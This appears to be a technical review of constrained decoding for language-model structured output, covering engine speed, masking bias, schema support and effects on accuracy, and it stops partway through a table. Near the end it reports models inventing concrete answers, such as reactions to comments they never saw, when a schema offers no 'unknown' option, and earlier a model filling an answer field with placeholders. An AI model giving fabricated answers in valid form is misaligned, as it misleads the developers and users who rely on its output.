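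Some tokens contain only part of a character, such as one of the bytes that make up an emoji. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) handle these with an automaton that reads bytes instead of characters. They also criticise how Outlines handled grammars at the time, because it looked only at the most recent element of the grammar and could misjudge a token that covered several.

### Keeping the cost low

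Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Checking each one against the required format at every step can take longer than running the model, so engines try to do most of the checks in advance or avoid them.

Before generation starts, Outlines builds an index of the tokens the format allows in each state of the automaton. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`.

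| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only digits | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| A decimal point, with or without digits | `42`, `1` |

During generation, the software only has to look up the current state, and the time this takes doesn't grow with the vocabulary. But the developer has to wait for the index to be built the first time a schema is used.

An index of this kind can't cover every state of a pushdown automaton, because the stack can grow without limit. But the validity of most tokens depends only on the top of the stack, so XGrammar checks those in advance and stores the results. It checks the rest during generation, including tokens such as `"]}`, because their validity also depends on what is further down the stack.

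With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens needed this second kind of check. XGrammar then works out what can follow each rule of the grammar, which eliminates most of these tokens in advance and leaves 120. It also computes the mask on the ordinary processor while the graphics card runs the model. In tests by Dong and colleagues, these and other optimisations cut the time to compute a mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds per token. Turning XGrammar on raised the total time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request.

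llguidance is the engine of the Guidance AI project, and it does little in advance. According to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), it uses an Earley parser that its developers have optimised for JSON schemas. An Earley parser keeps track of every grammar rule that the text so far could be partway through, and llguidance works out the allowed tokens from that record as it goes.

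Geng and colleagues timed several engines with Llama 3.1 8B. Guidance in the table is the project's main library. These are medians for schemas that describe function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments for a piece of code:

| Engine | Preparing the schema | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | None | 15.4 ms |
| Guidance | Under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms |
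| Outlines | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms |

Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because it doesn't run the model when only one continuation is possible. For example, every reply to the list prompt has to begin with `{"plan": ["`, so Guidance can insert that text directly. XGrammar didn't work with the same model-running software, so Geng and colleagues compared it with Guidance in a separate test, where XGrammar took 67 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 37.

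These timings date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured preparation times of 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar and an average of 2 to 5 seconds for Outlines. *XGrammar-2* (2026) is designed for agents that supply new grammars while the system is running. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports computing masks for JSON schemas up to 30 times faster than earlier methods by checking the stack once per step instead of testing tokens separately. For short planning answers, speed is now rarely a reason to avoid constrained decoding.

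### Masking can change which answer the model prefers

Masking blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce a valid output after each remaining token. This can push the model towards outputs that it would rarely have written without the mask.

Suppose the schema lists the 18 actions, but the prompt doesn't. The model starts its first action with `put` with probability 0.6 and with `unstack` with probability 0.4. It usually completes `put` as something like `put C on the table`, which isn't one of the 18 actions. Only 10% of the replies that start with `put` are valid, compared with 90% of those that start with `unstack`.

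Both `put` and `unstack` can begin a valid action, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Once the software picks `put`, the only allowed continuation is `-down`. The mask therefore changes the model's sensible first move into a different action, `put-down`, which is impossible because the hand is empty.

The developer could also let the model write 100 replies freely and keep only the valid ones. This is called conditioning on a valid output.

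| First token | Free replies | Valid replies | Share of valid replies | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `put` (A) | 60 | 6 | 14% | 60% |
| `unstack` (B) | 40 | 36 | 86% | 40% |

The calculation for A is:

```
0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14
```

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with Mixtral in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only `00000` and any five-digit string starting with 1, and just 30% of the outputs ended in 1. Mixtral often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only `00000`.

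Masking doesn't make any valid output less likely than it was without constraints, however. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that the probability of a complete valid output is:

```
masked probability = model's probability / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

Each `Z` is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't lower the result. In the example, masking raises the share of valid replies starting with `unstack` from 36% of all free replies to 40%, but raises the share starting with `put` from 6% to 60%, because it removes far more probability along the `put` path.

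So masking is slightly better than no constraint for getting a plan that starts with `unstack`, and much worse than keeping only the valid replies. The difference largely disappears if the model usually follows the format without masking. If the prompt lists the 18 actions and 99% of replies are valid after either token, keeping only the valid replies also gives A a probability of 0.6. This is a good reason to describe the format in the prompt even when the software enforces it.

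### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for sampling valid outputs in the same proportions as conditioning would. To do this one token at a time, the software would have to weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid output:

```
q(v) is proportional to p(v) × c(v)

c(v) = the probability that the model, writing freely after v,
       would end up with a valid output
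```

In the example, `c` is 0.1 for `put` and 0.9 for `unstack`. Ordinary masking treats both as 1. Computing `c` exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid replies. This preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid replies, but it can take a very long time. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for a database program, and only 2 of 500 replies fitted the grammar.

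Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and improves its estimates of `c` with each sample. Suppose the first sample starts with `put`, and 90% of the model's probability after `put` is on invalid tokens. ASAp then lowers `c` for `put` from 1 to 0.1. The estimate for `unstack` is still 1, so the probability of `put` in the second sample is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or 13%. After a sample that starts with `unstack`, ASAp lowers that estimate to 0.9, and the probability of `put` becomes the correct 14%.

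Real grammars have many more branches, and the software must find the invalid ones by sampling. ASAp can need thousands of samples before its estimates are accurate. On the database scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the correct proportions than samples from plain masking.

Another proposed method starts with an output generated with masking, cuts it off at a random point and uses masking again to write a new ending. It then either keeps the new version or returns to the old one, with a chance that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to them. Every version is valid, and repeating the process brings the samples closer to the correct proportions.

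In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate `c` in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 replies without constraints and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict whether a reply will be valid from the next token and the parser's current state, and use its predictions to adjust the masked probabilities. Measured by KL divergence, the result was on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

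*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to work well under masking, which adds no cost when the model is in use.

All these methods are limited for planning because, at best, they restore the model's original relative probabilities among valid outputs. If the model gives a well-formed plan that doesn't reach the goal a higher probability than one that does, grammar-aligned decoding will still produce the failing plan more often.

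### Valid output can still be wrong or incomplete

An example from Willard and Louf shows that an answer can fit the required format and still be wrong. They asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it wrote a rambling reply that gave the year as about 1895. With a pattern that required 19 followed by two digits, it answered `1952`, which has the right form, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

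Chavan measured form and content separately in a test of five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema, and with either Outlines or XGrammar all of them did. Constrained decoding also corrected some of the content. For example, it made two models write prices as numbers instead of text such as `"4.98"`.

Other errors remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model only ever called the search function, which the schema allowed. Another model called both functions under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The percentages are rough because there were only 14 tasks.

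The output can also be cut off before it is complete. At each step, masking guarantees only that a valid ending is still possible. If the model reaches its token limit after `{"plan": ["unstack C A", "put-down C"`, the software returns invalid JSON even though every token was allowed. OpenAI lists this as an exception to its guarantee.

A schema can make repetition more likely if it sets no maximum length for the list. The model can then repeat `"pick-up B", "put-down B"` until it runs out of tokens, and every entry will be valid. Setting a maximum prevents this, but only if the decoding engine enforces it.

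### Which parts of a schema do engines enforce?

JSON Schema, the standard language for these descriptions, has dozens of features, and no engine that Geng and colleagues tested supported all of them. Their benchmark contains 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software projects. They recorded whether each engine accepted a schema, then generated one output and checked it with a separate validator.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of schemas the engine accepted, and the second is the percentage for which it also produced a valid output.

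| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | Under 1 |

The open-source engines all used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. An engine could also fail by running out of time rather than by producing invalid output. Geng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 seconds of preparation or 40 seconds of generation, and most of the failures for Outlines were timeouts. Lists of allowed values and limits on list length were among the features that slowed Outlines down,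 and a schema for plans is likely to use both.

The table shows that OpenAI rejected most of the difficult schemas, but nearly all the outputs for those it accepted were valid. XGrammar accepted more of the largest schemas than any other engine but produced valid outputs for fewer than half of those.

Geng and colleagues tested constrained decoding engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and allowed a forbidden output in only 1. Developers see a compilation error, but they get no warning when an engine ignores a rule.

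Guidance did best overall, but the benchmark belongs to the Guidance project, whose developers may have had an advantage in choosing what to test. The results are also almost two years old, so they are better evidence that support varies widely than of which engine is best today. The schema for the three-block plan has a single field and is closer to the function calls in the first column, which every engine handled fairly well.

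### What the commercial services offer

OpenAI combines training with constrained decoding. In 2024, it reported that training alone had brought a version of GPT-4o to 93% on its test of complicated schemas, and that adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. The first request with a new schema usually took up to 10 seconds longer, and sometimes up to a minute, because the service had to process the schema.

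OpenAI's current guide still says the feature supports much, but not all, of JSON Schema. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the reply doesn't follow the schema, and the service puts the refusal in a separate field. That field is for refusals of unsafe requests, not for planning problems with missing information.

Google warns in its documentation that its service "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas", according to *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum. The developer who wrote the post complains that the documentation gives no limit. The same schema worked with OpenAI's models, and with Google's open model Gemma run locally.

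The limits also depend on which company hosts the model. Databricks, which offers models from several developers, accepts at most 64 keys in a schema and doesn't enforce a schema's limits on the size of objects and lists, so setting a maximum plan length would have no effect. For Anthropic's Claude models, it accepts only full schemas, not the looser JSON mode.

Some services can enforce only JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Constrained decoding was available for all four with OpenAI's models, but only for JSON with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A developer who wants to force a bare `6` from either of those two models would have to force an object such as `{"length": 6}` instead and extract the number from it.

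### Empty replies and faulty engines

Some formats allow an empty reply by accident. Every part of Willard and Louf's example pattern for decimal numbers, `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*`, is optional, so it accepts `42` and `.2` but also a lone decimal point or nothing. The model can therefore produce the end marker immediately. Similarly, a schema for the list prompt accepts `{"plan": []}` unless the schema sets a minimum length.

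A reply can also fail because no allowed token is left. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before picking one. In the integer example, a system that kept only the two most likely tokens, `To` and `The`, and then applied the mask would have nothing to choose from. Applying the mask first avoids the problem.

Engines also have bugs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect output, although the paper presents a competing tool. In the GitKraken test described earlier, requests with a schema produced empty replies and `1{ "count": 1 }`, which a working mask would have blocked.

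Enforcement can work for one format and fail for another, even on the same model. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano's score on maths problems fell by 59 points when OpenAI's service enforced an XML grammar, but rose by 2 points when it enforced a JSON schema.

OpenAI's guide says developers don't need to validate the format of replies, but it lists refusals and incomplete replies as exceptions. It makes sense to keep the parser and the schema check because of these exceptions and the differences between engines. Both take almost no time to run, and they catch truncated replies and violations of rules that the engine didn't enforce.

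## Does asking for only the answer make the answer worse?

Asking for only the answer can make the answer worse, and the loss is likely to be largest when the model has nowhere to work it out. Published results seem to conflict because experiments often change two of the three possible causes at once. A different comparison isolates each cause.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
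| No room to reason | Working followed by a number, against the number alone |
| Being asked for a format | Free text, against JSON with a field for reasoning |
| Masking | The same JSON prompt, with and without enforcement |

### Where the plan gets worked out

The reply `6` to the number prompt contains no plan, but the model still needs most of the information in one. The hand uses two actions each time it moves a block, so the answer depends on the number of moves. In the three-block problem, every block moves once, so the answer is 6. If B starts on top of C, B has to move twice and the answer is 8. Finding out that B moves twice requires working out at least part of the plan.

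The model could also guess by doubling the number of blocks, but this gives 6 for both starting positions, which is correct for only one of them.

A model can do this work in visible text, in a separate reasoning stage, or in the computation before its first token, which has a fixed size. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. Most theorists believe that tracking a long series of moves is, in general, outside this class. A problem with three blocks is far below any such limit, and the proof doesn't predict the size at which a particular model will fail.

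Even with the list prompt, where the actions record some of the intermediate work, the model has to choose its first action before it has written anything.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a structured format. Their tests included solving school maths problems and joining the last letters of several names. The company behind Outlines, dottxt, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because the structured and unstructured conditions differed in more than format.

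If one prompt encourages step-by-step reasoning and the other mainly describes JSON fields, a difference in accuracy could come from the instructions rather than the output format. The parser can also create a difference if it fails to recognize correct answers in one format.

Both sides tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Later researchers have responded to the objection by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the decoder.

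### What the request costs and what masking adds

Lee and colleagues compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks.

For the three reasoning tasks, an answer counted as right even if the reply broke the format, so that parsing failures would not be mistaken for reasoning failures. Every format had a place for reasoning before the answer. The experiment therefore measures how much the format and masking hurt performance, but not how much an answer-only prompt does.

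For the open-weight models, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average when the prompt included a grammar and examples. Masking lowered them by a further 1.6 points. The table averages the reasoning tasks over all formats and several versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when asked for the format | Change when the format was also enforced |
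|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

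On average, the request didn't lower the scores of the three newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 nano's 15.9-point drop comes from the masking failure described earlier, which affected XML, Markdown and LaTeX but not JSON. Under the XML grammar, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, so the grammar wasn't the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly on JSON.

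Asking for only the answer may make the answer worse partly because it leaves the model less room to reason. In the open-weight models, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. But each model answered each question only once per condition, at a temperature that allows random variation, so some answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same.

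A required reasoning field can also help. In free text, OLMo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the logic puzzles with a quick guess and no working. The structured formats prevented this. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on these puzzles when asked for a structured format. Of the four tasks, the puzzles are the closest to planning because they require satisfying several constraints at once.

### A proof that masking can't hurt, and where it applies

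Nguyen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions masking can't make the right answer less likely. As the previous section explained, masking divides the probability of a valid output by numbers no greater than 1, so it can't lower that probability. The proof applies this to the right answer under two assumptions:

1. The model has already written some working, and this working is the same with and without masking.
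2. The required format allows the right answer, so masking blocks none of its tokens.

Suppose the model has worked through the three-block problem and is about to write its answer. It gives `6` a probability of 0.70, `3` a probability of 0.05, and the asterisks that would start bold text a probability of 0.25. Masking the asterisks raises the probability of `6` to 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. If the model had given the asterisks no probability, masking them would have changed nothing.

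Assuming that the reasoning is fixed leaves out the case that matters most for answer-only prompts, where masking starts at the first token and the model can't write any reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that masking the reasoning as well as the answer can help or hurt, depending on whether it removes more bad lines of reasoning or good ones.

The proof also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. The integer example from the section on constrained decoding shows how much this matters. Without masking, the model started 80% of its replies with `To` or `The` and 12% with `6`. Suppose it reaches the right answer in 90% of the replies that start with a word, and stops after the number in the others.

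| | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that consist of `6` | 12% | 60% |
| Right answers inside other text | 72% | 0% |
| Strict score | 12% | 60% |
| Lenient score | 84% | 60% |

Masking raises the strict score by 48 points and lowers the lenient score by 24. It therefore helps developers whose parsers accept only a bare number, but hurts those who can extract a number from prose.

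### What happens when the prompts match

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, one of which only extracted answers. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the second, it reasons freely, and the software forces a JSON answer when the model would otherwise stop. In the third, it reasons freely, and a second call to a model extracts the answer. Each cell below gives accuracy on school maths problems, first when the prompt only requested the format and then when the software enforced it.

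| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON | Free reasoning, then a second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 → 71.8 | 74.7 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 86.7 | 82.9 → 86.7 | 83.6 → 84.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7 → 90.9 | 89.4 → 91.4 | 88.8 → 90.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2 → 91.9 | 90.4 → 93.9 | 91.1 → 92.6 |

Enforcement helped in every case tested, but the largest gains depend on strict scoring. Only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON replies could be parsed without enforcement, and the scoring rejected any JSON object inside a code fence. Stripping the fences would probably have produced much of the same gain without any masking.

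Some of the gains also came from limiting which answers the model could give. The maths schema accepted only non-negative integers, for example, and the schema for joining the last letters of four names accepted exactly four letters. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely on that task, enforcing JSON left its accuracy at 53.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model listed the right letters (o, y, a and a) but wrote `oya` without the rule and `oyaa` with it.

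Planning problems sometimes allow rules like this. A shortest plan for the three blocks starts and ends with an empty hand, so its length must be even. A schema that allowed only even numbers would rule out `3` and `5` in the integer example, leaving only `6`. But the developer would have supplied part of the solution, and the model would be no better at planning.

Some small models still did worse when they reasoned inside JSON, even with full enforcement. On the four-name task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3.5 27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%, respectively, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better inside JSON.

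### Small models with nowhere to reason

Unlike the other studies, *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a schema with a field for the answer but none for reasoning. Three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 simple problems, such as counting the balls in a box after some are added and removed.

| | JSON requested | Answer-only schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 61.5% | 100% |
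| Right answers, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid replies with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Masking removed nearly half of the right answers, but most of those had been in replies that software couldn't use. On the arithmetic problems, which closely match the integer example, the share of right answers in any form fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, while the share in a usable form rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. The main change for a program is that failures become harder to notice, because a wrong answer in valid JSON raises no error.

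The effect varied by model. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 20 points and Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 12, but SmolLM2 gained about 6 because it had done badly when the prompt only requested JSON. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray also ran a calendar test in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a JSON object. When the prompt requested the format but the software didn't enforce it, all 200 replies were valid and 91.5% had the right details. When the software enforced the same schema, all 200 were still valid but only 48.0% had the right details. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as a valid booking for 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

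This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If every unenforced reply already fitted the schema, a mask that blocked only invalid tokens should have made almost no difference. The engine must have changed something else, perhaps by requiring a field order or spacing style that the validator didn't require. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but did find that SmolLM2's accuracy on the main problems depended on which of two serving programs ran it. The fall is large enough that developers should test for correct content, as well as valid JSON, on the system they plan to use.

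### Drafting before masking

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose a remedy called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the structured answer under a mask, with the draft in its context. In the three-block problem, the model would work through the moves in the draft and then write `{"length": 6}`.

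The draft helps because it contains the working and makes the required tokens more probable, so the mask has less to remove. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as `log(1/Z)`. In the integer example, `Z` is 0.20, so the distortion is about 1.6. If a draft raised `Z` to 0.95, the distortion would fall to about 0.05.

On the GSM8K school maths problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 15.2% with masking alone to 39.0%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86.4% to 95.2%. The scores count only answers that are both right and in the required format.

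Reddy and colleagues also measured, on 500 harder maths problems, how much the request and the masking each worsened the answers. The JSON schema in this test had a list of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Draft, then JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
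| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Asking for only the answer lowered scores by at most 5 points, while masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues found the opposite.

Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The first two columns count right answers in any format. In a separate strict test where the prompt requested JSON but nothing enforced it, the 7B model scored 40.4% and the 14B model 47.0%, almost the same as with enforcement. So masking lost few usable answers for these models. Most of the right answers that it lost were in replies that a strict parser would have rejected, as in the integer example.

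This can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also scored leniently and found a small effect. But their average of 1.6 points covers four formats and three tasks. For maths in JSON, masking lowered scores by a further 4.3 points on average, and by 10.9 for SmolLM3 3B. They also found that an automatic answer checker exaggerated the total loss from structured formats on maths, which was 10.1 points with the checker and 6.6 when a language model judged the answers. Reddy and colleagues used older models, and their comparison would have the same bias if it missed correct answers written in an unusual way.

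The evidence therefore doesn't support a single figure for how much masking worsens answers. The effect was small for most recent models that had room to reason, and sometimes large for small or older models.

### Reason first, then format

Developers can separate reasoning from formatting by making two calls. In the first, the model solves the problem in free text, and in the second, it puts the result into the required form. For the list prompt, the second call would receive the worked solution and return only the JSON object with its six actions.

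Lee and colleagues tested this reason-then-format method on the open-weight models, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Accuracy was an average of 6.8 points higher than with a single call in the required format. It rose significantly in 42 combinations and fell in 2. The method also recovered some of the lost quality on the writing tasks. Qwen3 8B lost 13.7 points when it had to write directly in LaTeX, but only 6.1 when it wrote freely and then converted the text.

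The second call sometimes changes the first answer instead of copying it. Some models did better with two calls than in free text, including Qwen3 8B, which scored about 7 points higher on the science questions. The second call included the question as well as the first answer, so the model had a chance to correct itself.

Copying a draft into the final answer can make a right answer wrong. Reddy and colleagues tested four models and found that 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, compared with at most 3.3% of incorrect drafts. Plans are probably easier to copy than mathematical expressions, but a program should still check that every action in the final answer appears in the draft, much as Yao and colleagues did for medical measurements.

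Two calls also use more tokens, which accounts for part of the benefit. Without a shared limit, drafting raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score on the harder maths problems from 15.0% to 38.2%. When Reddy and colleagues limited both methods to 600 tokens in total, drafting raised it from 14.0% to 17.4%. Drafting needs enough tokens to work, and 300 is probably too few for many of these drafts, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the method is ineffective.

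A separate reasoning stage offers a similar benefit within one call. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, turning it on significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, though some of this came from better reasoning in general. Qwen3 32B, for example, improved from 84.4% to 93.7% on maths even in free text. When structured formats and free text both had a reasoning stage, most of the loss from structured formats disappeared on the reasoning tasks, but not on the writing tasks, where it sometimes grew.

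Even with hidden reasoning, accuracy can drop at the answer stage. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model got 63.2% of the harder maths problems right with free answers. When Reddy and colleagues let it reason freely and applied masking only to the answer, it got 51.2%. When they instead passed its draft to another small model for formatting, the score was 62.6%. The result comes from one small model, and it again conflicts with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues unless masking excluded answers that the free-text scoring accepted.

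Better evidence for planning comes from much stronger models. Corrêa and colleagues' prompt allowed only the plan between two tags, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before it replies, solved more tasks than the best conventional planner. They didn't test a prompt that let the model show its working, so we don't know whether the restriction lowered its score. Developers who use such a model can usually ask for only the answer if reasoning stays on and has enough tokens.

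### Why the leading olympiad teams asked only for answers

The top three teams in the open part of the linguistics olympiad challenge used answer-only prompts, although the problems required a lot of reasoning. Limits on time and memory may explain this. Sánchez and colleagues gave each system one graphics card with 16 GB of memory and 30 minutes for all 14 tasks, which is about two minutes per task, including the time to load the model. Runs that went over the time limit failed. Nine of the top ten teams used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the largest that would fit.

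The top three all used Qwen2.5, which has no separate reasoning stage, so writing out any working would have used some of the same 30 minutes and added text to the reply. Extra text was risky because the scoring went by position.

This doesn't show that reasoning was useless, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored far higher without the same limits on time and hardware. With so little time and such a strict format, the likely gain from more reasoning may have been too small to justify the risk of losing answers.

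### Less varied answers

A format can make answers more alike even when it doesn't make them less accurate. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested 44 models on 31 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". Each model answered each prompt four times as a single word and four times as a JSON object containing one word.

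Parikh measured how unusual a model's answers were compared with those of the other models. The measure, surprisal, is the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's share of the other models' replies. An answer that makes up half of those replies has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter has 2 bits. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON. When the models could pick any word, "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

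The size of the change varied widely between models. Only six changed by a statistically significant amount individually, all towards the most common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. A format can also change which answer a model gives most often. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in 20 chat replies but chose it in all 20 JSON replies.

Asking for JSON in the prompt caused nearly all of this effect. Among the 36 models whose providers could enforce the schema, the average was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON and 1.53 when the provider also enforced the schema. XML had a similar effect to JSON. YAML and CSV had no significant overall effect, and square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects the main reason is training models to call software tools, which mostly uses JSON and XML.

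A loss of variety doesn't matter for the number prompt, which has one right answer, or for the three-block list prompt, which has only one six-action plan. Larger problems often have many valid plans, and a developer may want several different ones to validate. In the single-word results, JSON made different models agree more often but hardly changed the variety within each model's own answers. The number of different answers divided by the number of replies fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. If the same holds for plans, variety would fall more when sampling several models than when sampling one model repeatedly.

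## Does a required format make models invent facts and actions?

A required format can make a model invent an answer it would have declined to give in prose. The clearest evidence comes from one model, GPT-5.5, which filled in forms about social-media comments it had never seen. Many other models invent answers in any format, and the tests on planning problems don't separate the effect of the format from other causes.

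### A form with no place for "unknown"

As the first section explained, the answer to the number prompt could be 6 or 8 if the prompt doesn't say where block B is. A model can point out the missing information by breaking the format if the prompt only requests that format, but not if the software enforces it.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to `The`, as the start of "The prompt doesn't say where B is", 0.08 to `6` and 0.02 to `8`. Masking removes `The` and raises `6` to 0.80. The program then receives `6` four times out of five, with no sign that the model would usually have written that B's location was missing.

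Developers can let a model decline within the schema by adding an escape value, such as `null` or "insufficient evidence". But masking disallowed tokens preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed ones, so an escape value that was unlikely compared with the other allowed options stays unlikely.

### The same question in three formats

Usman kept the input and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer. The main test used 40 social-media posts with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Since the input contained no reactions, a program could count any concrete answer in the JSON as a fabrication. A language model judged the prose answers. There were three formats:

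- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with escape values:** every field also accepted `insufficient_evidence` or `null`.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction. No field had an escape value.

The table shows how often each model fabricated an answer. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

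| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
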